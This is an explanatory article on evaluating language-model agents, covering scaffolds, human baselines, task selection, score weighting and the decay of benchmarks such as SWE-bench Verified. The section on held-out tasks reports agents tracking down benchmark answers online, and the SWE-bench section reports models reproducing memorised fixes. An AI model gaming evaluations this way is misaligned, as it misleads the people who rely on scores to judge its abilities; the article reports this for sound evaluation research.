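# Human baselines and metric suites for evaluating language-model agents

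## What an agent evaluation consists of

An agent evaluation tests how well a language model completes tasks when it can take actions as well as write text. Software around the model lets it run commands, edit files or operate a browser. The model works through a fixed set of tasks, and a program, another model or a person grades the results. Evaluators often compare the agent's results with a human baseline, which is a measurement of how a described group of people performs on the same tasks. The results matter because many developers of the most capable models have committed to safety measures that depend on measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

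### One task from instruction to score

*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a suite of tasks in computational reproducibility, which test whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In the hardest version, the agent starts with a repository and a few questions about the results, such as a classifier's accuracy on the test data. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, find the right numbers in the output and write its answers to report.json.

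An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The model only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reduces the scaffold to three procedures. The first builds the model's input at each step from the instruction, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The second carries out the action the model proposes and records the result. The third decides when to stop.

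The agent works in an environment, here an isolated virtual machine that holds the repository. An attempt is a single run, from the instruction until the agent stops, and the transcript is the complete record of its tool calls, outputs and reasoning. When the attempt ends, the grader opens report.json and compares each answer with a range that the benchmark's makers accept. The attempt passes if every answer is within its range and fails otherwise. The leaderboard shows the success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass.

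Even versions of the same benchmark can differ in their usage limits and grading. The original CORE-Bench code stopped an agent after $4 of model usage per task. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made evaluations, has no cost limit unless the user adds a cap on tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Its grader also ignores stray punctuation at the end of a question or an answer.

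### The score belongs to the model and the scaffold together

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models through the same benchmarks, built CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold for CORE-Bench, so that only the model would change between leaderboard rows. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, where it scored 78%. The leaderboard's team reported the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with results for three other Claude models.

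| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The newer of the two Opus models scored nine points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. The Opus 4.5 run cost $87 with Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*, and $169 with CORE-Agent, according to its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The team was unsure why the model did better in Claude Code. The newer models may have been better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

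This reversal is probably unusual for CORE-Bench. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, and the hard version of CORE-Bench scored highest, at 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, scored lowest, at 0.15, with a wide uncertainty range (0.004 to 0.577).

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts in all. They then split the variation in scores into additive parts:

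score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The interaction is the part of a model-scaffold pair's average score that the general quality of its model and scaffold doesn't explain. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. These shares depend on what is compared, so the 58% may not hold for another set of models. For example, on tasks about finding facts in long patient records, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold when the analysis included all five models, but less when it included only the three main ones.

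On the calculation and record-search tasks, much of the scaffold's effect was on whether the agent gave an answer at all. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by 0.02 to 0.06 between scaffolds, while the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by as much as 0.54. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes whether a run ends normally with something the grader can read from whether it solves the task. Across 52,168 runs on six benchmarks, the ranking of scaffolds on both measures changed with the model and the benchmark.

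Changing the scaffold can shift a score by more than the differences people usually want to measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It notes that papers report shifts of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a model should therefore test it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusion changes. A firm choosing a product can test just the combination of model and scaffold it plans to deploy. Both should report the configuration with the score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) asks for at least the model version, the scaffold, the tool privileges, the rules for retries and timeouts, the execution environment, token usage where available,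 and data about the transcript or the grader.

### How agent evaluations differ from question-answer tests

A question-answer test checks one reply to one prompt against an answer key. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each of 20 steps had a 98% chance of going right and the agent couldn't fix its mistakes, about two attempts in three would succeed (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Real agents fix some of their errors, so this estimate is pessimistic. Agents also have to choose their tools as they go. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave models one large shared set of tools instead of a set fitted to each kind of task, and the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1.

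An agent's steps have side effects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that can finish with "Your flight has been booked" whether or not the database holds a reservation, so the grader has to check the database. It should probably also check for other bookings, since an agent that booked the right flight twice would pass a check that only confirms that the reservation exists.

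A task often has several valid solutions, and its writer may have thought of only one. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. On CORE-Bench, the leaderboard's team found grading errors in nine tasks, some of which arose because the grader rejected a reading that the instructions allowed. The team re-graded eight of the tasks by hand and dropped the other, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%. The new score may be too high, because a review that concentrates on failed tasks will not find answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

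Outcomes also vary between runs of the same agent on the same task. In the medical study, run-to-run variation accounted for as much as 40% of the variance on clinical data workflows, where successes were rare. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. For some uses, the variation itself matters. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average performance looks strong.

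### Four uses of human data

People enter an agent evaluation in four different roles, and a study that has them in one may lack them in the others.

The most familiar role of a human baseline is to supply a reference score against which to judge the agent. Kwa and colleagues used one for seven machine-learning research tasks on which success is a matter of degree. They counted an attempt as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

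People can also show that a task is solvable. CORE-Bench included only papers whose results had been validated by hand, to keep out impossible tasks. A task can still become unsolvable after this check. CORE-Bench later dropped one task that needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

Human data can also measure task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on each task and used the times of those who succeeded as the task's length. These lengths are the basis of the time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. The measured time depends heavily on who does the task. On a small set of fixes to the researchers' own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

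Lastly, people can supply the grading standard. For CORE-Bench, people ran every task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. With three runs, the textbook formula puts the limits about five standard deviations either side of the mean, so runs of 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918 would give an accepted range of roughly 0.900 to 0.930. If the three runs agree exactly, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to a single value, so even a tiny rounding difference counts as a wrong answer. This was one of the faults that had lowered Opus 4.5's score.

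CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results its makers could validate manually, so their own success rate on the tasks is 100% by construction. These checks therefore provide no human success rate to compare with the agent's 95%.

### The human-normalised score

The practice of building a human reference into the score itself comes from research on Atari video games. Raw scores there are hard to combine, since a decent human game of Breakout earns about 30 points and one of Seaquest about 42,000. *GDI* (2021) traces the human-normalised score to work by Bellemare and colleagues in 2013. It became widely known in 2015 through DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 games from the pixels on the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula, which puts random play at 0 and a professional games tester at 1, or 100%:

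human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play earns 10 points, a human 60 and the agent 85, the agent's normalised score is (85 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 1.5, which is 50% above the human's score of 1. If the human baseline instead comes from a better player who earns 110, the agent's score falls to (85 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.75, which is 25% below human level, even though its play has not changed.

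How an Atari agent compares with humans depends heavily on which humans set the baseline. The usual scale is based on the scores of a games tester whom DeepMind called a professional. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) labels that baseline "beginner" and uses world records as the reference instead. The median world record for 58 games was about 4,400% on the usual scale, while Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of about 200%. Measured against the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

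Rainbow's 30-minute limit explains little of the gap between its scores and those of the record holders, who played for hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and lifted the time limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a world record is the best result among a great many players, so an agent can fall far short of it and still beat nearly everyone. "Human level" therefore has no clear meaning here unless evaluators specify which humans they are using for comparison.

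The old reference values are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them as fixed constants, such as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human in Breakout. With these values, a gain of 28.8 points in Breakout counts as much as a gain of about 69,500 in Private Eye. An average over games can therefore depend largely on the few where the human barely outscored random play, which is a reason to look at the median too.

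Random behaviour scores zero on most language-model tasks; random commands will not reproduce a paper, for example. The formula then reduces to the agent's score divided by the human's, so any error in the human score directly affects the result.

### The evaluator's choices, in order

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, has published guidance on automated tests of language models. The guidance, *Best Practice*, has evaluators settle their purpose first. It does not cover agent evaluations, but notes that its practices apply to many of them. Extended to agents, its steps are roughly in the following order.

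1. Decide what claim the result should support, and whether the claim is about a model or about a model in one particular scaffold.
2. Define the ability in question and choose tasks that call for it, at a difficulty that separates the agents under test.
3. Decide whether the claim needs human data, in which of the four roles, and from whom. A ranking of models can do without a human baseline, but a claim to match people cannot.
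4. Write down what counts as success, choose the grader, and run a known working solution through it.
5. Fix the scaffold, the tools, the environment and the limits on time and money. The Network's guidance is to grade every model's output in the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ where the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
6. Choose how many attempts to make at each task and how to combine them into a metric, within what the budget allows.
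7. If the claim is that the agent matches people, set the largest shortfall that will still count as a match before seeing any results.
8. Begin with a small run and read the transcripts, above all those of failed attempts, before paying for the full one. With the strongest models, Anthropic warns, a task that fails on every one of many attempts is usually a broken task.

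## Choosing the tasks and building the suite

### From the claim to the tasks

A task suite is a sample from a larger body of work, and the evaluator's claim determines which body of work to sample. A firm that wants to know whether an agent can take over refund requests from its support staff can draw a random sample from last quarter's requests. There is no similar record to sample for a claim like "this agent can do office work", so the evaluator has to decide which kinds of work count, estimate how common each one is, and draw tasks from all of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to state what they have left out.

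Suites often become less representative of the work they were drawn from because their makers drop tasks they can't grade fairly. SWE-bench, for example, consists of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. They estimated that about 22% would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these longer tasks as it could, but they make up only 45 of the 500 in the final suite. These figures imply that about 12% of the longer tasks were kept, compared with 34% of the shorter ones. A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles tasks that take more than an hour.

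When a job has written rules, evaluators can measure how many of them a suite tests. τ-bench (tau-bench) is a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's policy while talking to a customer simulated by a language model. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used language models to estimate the share of policy rules that conflict with the customer's request in at least three tasks. For the 50 airline tasks in the latest version, the share was 31% with one judge model and 46% with another. The measure is evidently rough, but by either estimate, more than half of the airline's rules are tested this way in fewer than three tasks.

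### Three sources of tasks

Evaluators can take tasks from records of real work, ask experts to write them, or collect problems that current models fail to solve. Many suites combine these methods.

Real requests are the best evidence of what people want done, but few make usable tasks without changes. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,715 proposals that office workers based on their daily work. Experts kept 595 that met a real need and had a clear description and deliverable. A second screen kept the 282 that were long and difficult but feasible, and the team chose 100 of these. The team also removed subjective requirements and rebuilt the input files with a language model's help. The final suite represents long office jobs with checkable results, which are probably a small part of office work.

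The graders that come with existing records can also be unsuitable. A software project's tests check the fix its developers chose and may reject other correct fixes. If the records are public, models may also have trained on the solutions.

Experts can write a task description and a grader that match, and keep both private. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. This approach is expensive, and the mix of tasks reflects who wrote them. For *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks, and 50 of these are about developing games. Games probably make up a smaller share of the work people want from agents.

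Collecting problems that models fail keeps a suite hard enough to separate the best agents, but it biases comparisons with people. Suppose an agent and a group of people each solve 80 of 100 candidate tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 20 tasks the agent failed, people will solve about 16 of them, or 80%, while the agent will solve none, or a few if its results vary between runs. The two performed equally on the full set but now appear up to 80 points apart. In practice some tasks are hard for everyone, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still favours people.

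Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built *LiveAgentBench* from questions that people had posted online, dropping those that a model could answer by simple retrieval or without tools. On the remaining questions, people scored 69.25% and the best agent scored 35.29%. The filter probably accounts for some of that gap, since no matching filter removed questions that people found easy.

Choosing tasks because models fail them also concentrates broken tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of them had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full suite if all the others were sound. Keeping only the tasks that o3 struggled with would have produced a suite of mostly flawed tasks.

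An evaluator can keep all the hard tasks in a suite and still compare agents with people by also keeping a random sample of the easy ones. In the example above, the evaluator could keep all 20 failed tasks and a random 8 of the 80 solved ones, and count each of the 8 ten times. The weighted score then estimates performance on the original 100 tasks.

### Five suites compared

The table compares four well-known suites with OmegaUse-OfficeVal, which dates from the second half of 2026. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that need web search and reasoning, OSWorld tests desktop software use, and GDPval tests professional work across many occupations. The human figures for GAIA and OSWorld come from the papers that introduced those suites. The OSWorld score comes from a comparison of leading models by R&D World (2026), the GDPval score from the software vendor Vellum, and the τ-bench ranking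 from the article *Behold Mythos!*.

| Suite | Task source | Environment | Grader | Human reference | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions written by people | Web and supplied files | Match with a reference answer | 92% (2023) | Absent from R&D World's June 2026 comparison |
| OSWorld | Tasks in everyday software | Virtual desktop | Scripts that check the final state | About 72% on the original version (2024) | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, Claude Mythos Preview (June 2026) |
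| τ-bench | Scenarios written around a company policy | Simulated customer, tools and database | Comparison with the expected outcome | None | Claude Fable 5 ranked first on τ²-bench Telecom (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks written by professionals | Supplied files | Expert reviewers | The professionals' own work | 1,853 points on GDPval-AA v2, Claude Fable 5.1 (second half of 2026) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office workers' requests, rewritten | Linux container with file and command tools | Code written from detailed rubrics | 27.79 out of 100 | 17.91, GLM-5.2 (second half of 2026) |

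None of these rows shows whether agents match people. OSWorld's human figure comes from the original tasks, while the agent's score comes from a revised version. GDPval-AA is the testing company Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, and its points don't show how often a model matched a professional. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the human score uses the best of at least two submissions for each task, which inflates it. The agents there used five models from Chinese developers, so the strongest models might have scored well above 17.91.

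### How weights change the ranking

Most suites reduce their results to a weighted average of task scores:

suite score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score on a task and w is its weight. With equal weights, the result is the average task score. Evaluators can also give each family of tasks the same total weight, or weight each task by its price or the hours people need to complete it.

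Suppose a suite has three formatting tasks, which each take a person one hour and are worth $10 each, and one data-entry task, which takes seven hours and is worth $15. Agent A completes all three formatting tasks but fails the data-entry task. Agent B completes one formatting task and the data-entry task.

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| By family | (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% | (33% + 100%) / 2 = 67% |
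| By human hours | 3/10 = 30% | 8/10 = 80% |
| By price | 30/45 = 67% | 25/45 = 56% |

Agent A leads when the tasks are weighted equally or by price, and agent B leads when they are weighted by family or by hours. A firm that pays its staff by the hour probably cares most about hours, while one that outsources each job cares about price. The choice of weights also affects how noisy the score is. A common formula for the effective number of tasks, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 4 when the tasks are weighted equally but 1.9 when they are weighted by hours, because data entry then has most of the weight.

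A model's rank can depend on how many tasks a suite includes from each family. In *AgencyBench*'s overall average, Grok-4.1-Fast ranks fifth of nine models. It does badly on game development, which supplies 10 of the 32 scenarios (groups of related tasks), and well on tool use through a standard interface, which supplies 2. It would rank third if all six families counted equally.

On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, GLM-5.2 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 17.91 to 17.51 with equal weights. Zhou and colleagues also report totals weighted by hours and by price. Dividing these by the suite's 232 hours and $686 of work gives scores on the same scale:

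| Weights | People | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.8% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| By human hours | 23.4% | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| By price | 21.1% | 13.6% | 15.5% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first of the five models when tasks are weighted equally, but fourth when they are weighted by hours and third when they are weighted by price. Its lead with equal weights was less than half of one task, so it was nearly tied with the second-place model. The price weights are also uncertain. People who had outsourced similar work provided prices for about a fifth of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest. The prices average about $3 per hour of human work in China, and relative prices may differ elsewhere.

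An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results and apply the same weights to people and agents. Reporting each family's score as well lets readers apply their own weights.

### What has to match for scores to be comparable

Comparing two agents' scores on the same tasks tells us little if the agents ran under very different conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results on nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They then built software that can run any scaffold that has a small standard interface on any of the benchmarks, and used it for 21,730 attempts with nine models.

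A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as it did on CORE-Bench. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models in one called SeeAct. A general-purpose scaffold did worse than benchmark-specific scaffolds in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

*AgencyBench* reports that proprietary models do best in their developers' own scaffolds. Its makers ran six models on 10 of the 32 scenarios, in three scaffolds. Five of the models show the range of results:

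| Model | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

The evidence that models do better in their own developer's scaffold comes mostly from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, which could easily be chance with 10 scenarios. Still, GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in AgencyBench's scaffold and trails by 12.6 when each model uses its developer's own. A test of whether a model matches people is probably fairer with the model's best available scaffold, since professionals also work with tools they know.

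The scaffold can even contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code included actual benchmark tasks among its worked examples, and they discarded the results from that scaffold.

Limits on tokens and time also need to match, or at least appear beside the score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, documents one configuration in detail in *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent gets up to 2 million new tokens and 20 million tokens reread from cache, and a reminder of its remaining budget after each step. These limits are high enough that only agents stuck in loops tend to reach them. Tighter limits can make the score depend on brevity rather than ability. However, a higher reasoning setting didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

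The number of attempts and any help between them can change a ranking. On AgencyBench, a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both passed 28.1% of the time with at most one round of feedback. With two rounds, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5%. AgencyBench calls these figures Pass@1 and Pass@2, although pass@k usually refers to separate attempts without feedback.

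A model's name doesn't fully identify what the evaluator tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice, and that resellers may serve compressed versions under the same name. Safeguards can also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but R&D World reports that they scored 84.3% and 88.0%, respectively, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of command-line tasks. Fable 5 refused on safety grounds in 20.9% of attempts.

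Finally, evaluators may use different tasks or versions under the same suite name. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less. A change of version can matter more. Claude Fable 5 has 1,932 points on the first version of GDPval-AA, according to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, and 1,723 on the second, according to Vellum.

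### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Suites lose their value when models learn the answers, flawed tasks determine the ranking, or the best agents solve nearly every task, and all three happened to SWE-bench Verified.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that a project's developers had fixed. The agent sees the issue and the old code, and has to write a change that passes the developers' tests. OpenAI created the suite in August 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original suite to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the review removed broken tasks and not just hard ones.

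By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI audited the tasks that o3 struggled with. Despite the earlier screening, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

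OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short piece of the task description, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on release notes that mentioned a parameter required by the hidden tests. The audit doesn't show how many points models gained from such knowledge, but OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

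Scores on the old suite kept rising. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026, or about 22 failures in 500 tasks. Even if all of those failures were on flawed tasks, the model passed around 60 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps OpenAI overestimated some of the flaws, or the model remembered or guessed what the tests required. In either case, a difference of a few points between the top models is poor evidence about which is better at fixing software.

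SWE-bench Pro did not last long as a replacement. Its tasks also come from the history of software projects, and the top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation to use the suite and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of all tasks could pass incomplete work, a flaw that raises scores. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

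### What held-out tasks and new versions can repair

Held-out tasks, which the suite's makers keep private, mainly protect against contamination. They stop developers from accidentally training on the answers and agents from looking them up. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents tracked down a benchmark's answers online. For public tasks, evaluators can block network access and delete project history from after the task's starting point, as Epoch AI does, but these steps can't remove what a model learned in training.

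Keeping tasks private makes flawed ones harder for outsiders to find. A reasonable compromise is to split the tasks at random, publish one part and keep the other private. Readers can then inspect the published tasks, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably seen them before.

New versions can correct flawed tasks and replace those that have leaked or become too easy. τ-bench's developers, for instance, have published corrections to individual tasks. Each revision makes old scores harder to compare with new ones, so evaluators should run some of the same agents on both versions. After a major upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. METR, which tracks how long a task agents can complete, has also changed its suite.

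If a new version of the suite only drops tasks, evaluators can recalculate the human baseline from the tasks that remain. If it adds tasks or changes what they require, people have to attempt the new or changed tasks.

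## Choosing and timing the people for a human baseline

A human baseline measures how particular people performed under particular conditions, and changing either can shift the result by more than the gap between the human and agent scores. The evaluator has to decide who takes part, how well they know the work, which tools they may use, how long they have, what they are paid for, and which of their results count.

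### Which people

The claim an evaluation is meant to support should determine who is in the baseline, just as it determines the tasks. A firm that wants an agent to handle refund requests should compare it with the firm's own support staff. A claim about a broader group, such as office workers, needs recruits who plausibly represent that group. Zhou and colleagues wanted OmegaUse-OfficeVal to show what a junior office worker can do, so they recruited 20 people, interviewed them and had them complete sample tasks. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The researchers think these professionals are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter.

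Screening raises a baseline too. If only a third of applicants pass the sample task, the results describe that third. Evaluators often want this, but readers need to know how many people applied and how many passed.

People who helped to build the suite shouldn't take part, since they know what the grader checks for. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build a working AI agent for a business, starting from a conversation with a simulated client. Its human baseline excluded people from tasks they had written. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about research projects recorded in workplace chat, code and documents, likewise used researchers who had not helped to build it.

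Broad suites also require matching people to tasks, because no one is qualified for every task. Kwa and colleagues tried to give each person suitable tasks, but some people still lacked the necessary expertise. When someone fails for that reason, the result mostly reflects how the tasks were assigned rather than the task itself.

### How much they already know

Skilled people can be slow if they don't know the code, the client or the house rules. Kwa and colleagues took several real issues from their own analysis code and timed how long the maintainers and outside contractors took to fix them. Four issues have times for both groups. The maintainers also scored each contractor's fix, giving 1 to a fix they could merge unchanged.

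| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Score of contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Weights in a resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Second part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers rests on very little data, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The smallest ratio is also too low, because that contractor's fix still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

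The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every issue, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks more like a fixed period spent learning the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. If so, the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time should shrink on longer jobs. With 80 extra minutes, a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take a contractor only a third longer.

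Some results from SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this. The developers' time estimates for that suite assumed an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes to contractors without that preparation, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours, as estimated.

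The right amount of context depends on what the comparison is for. Agents usually start a task with only the instructions and files, so newcomers are the fairer reference for ability. On the internal issues, the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. But for a firm estimating how much staff time an agent would save, the relevant people are its staff. An agent that adds the comments in ten files has done 93 minutes of a contractor's work but has saved the maintainer five minutes, minus the time spent checking the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task in its suite is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

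### Which tools, and whether to allow AI

People and agents should have access to the same files, software and websites unless the claim is about a difference in tools. Kwa and colleagues put both in the same computing environment. For LiveAgentBench, Li and colleagues instead tested commercial agents with only their built-in tools, and counted a task as failed if the product could not accept the attached file. Gemini Deep Research could not take images, video or audio and scored zero on all three kinds of task, while people scored between 60.5% and 80%. This comparison is fair for choosing a product, but part of the gap comes from a missing upload feature, not from the model's reasoning.

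A baseline from people working without AI shows how the agent compares with unaided human work, while a baseline from people who can use AI shows whether a person with an assistant still does better than an agent working alone. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the result of the second changes over time because the baseline improves whenever the assistants do.

In one study, Kwa and colleagues used human baselines both with and without AI tools. For HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, they barred AI tools, recorded people's screens and discarded attempts that broke the rule. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, they used earlier results from people who had access to AI, and they warn that this may have raised the human scores.

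In AppSci-Bench, people could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and Srivastava and colleagues compared them with an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8. The scaffolds differed, but the comparison comes close to measuring what a person adds to a given model. The human contribution in SlackBench is less clear, because people could use "AI tools such as Claude Code", and Claude Code scored up to 73.7% there without a person. Without a record of how people used their assistants, nobody can tell how much the people themselves contributed to the human score.

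An evaluator measuring a task's difficulty should probably bar participants from using AI, since completion times recorded with AI would go out of date with each new model. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent could replace people in their current jobs, participants should work as they normally do, and the evaluator should report which AI assistant they used and its version.

### How long they have, and what they earn money for

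Giving people and agents the same number of minutes rarely makes sense, because agents usually work faster. In AppSci-Bench, people had a soft limit of four hours, while the agent with Opus 4.8 typically finished in about 13 minutes. Whether a limit stops either side from finishing matters more than whether both sides get the same limit. A person who runs out of time is scored as failing even if another hour would have been enough, so a short limit can make slowness look like inability. If success is a matter of degree, evaluators can avoid picking a single limit by saving people's work at intervals and scoring each version.

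The pay scheme affects how long people persist. Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for completing an HCAST task and for finishing faster than other people. This gave contractors a reason to hurry, but also to guess or to give up on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more. The contractors' own 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half, well below the roughly eight hours that might be expected when people are paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the result artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to come from the incentives.

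Zhou and colleagues made it harder for workers to give up. An expert checked each submission and sent back inadequate work, and the recorded time included revisions. Workers earned no points for a task if their first version failed the check, and earned extra points if they were much faster than a colleague. Each day, the top quarter of workers received 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter received 1.25 times.

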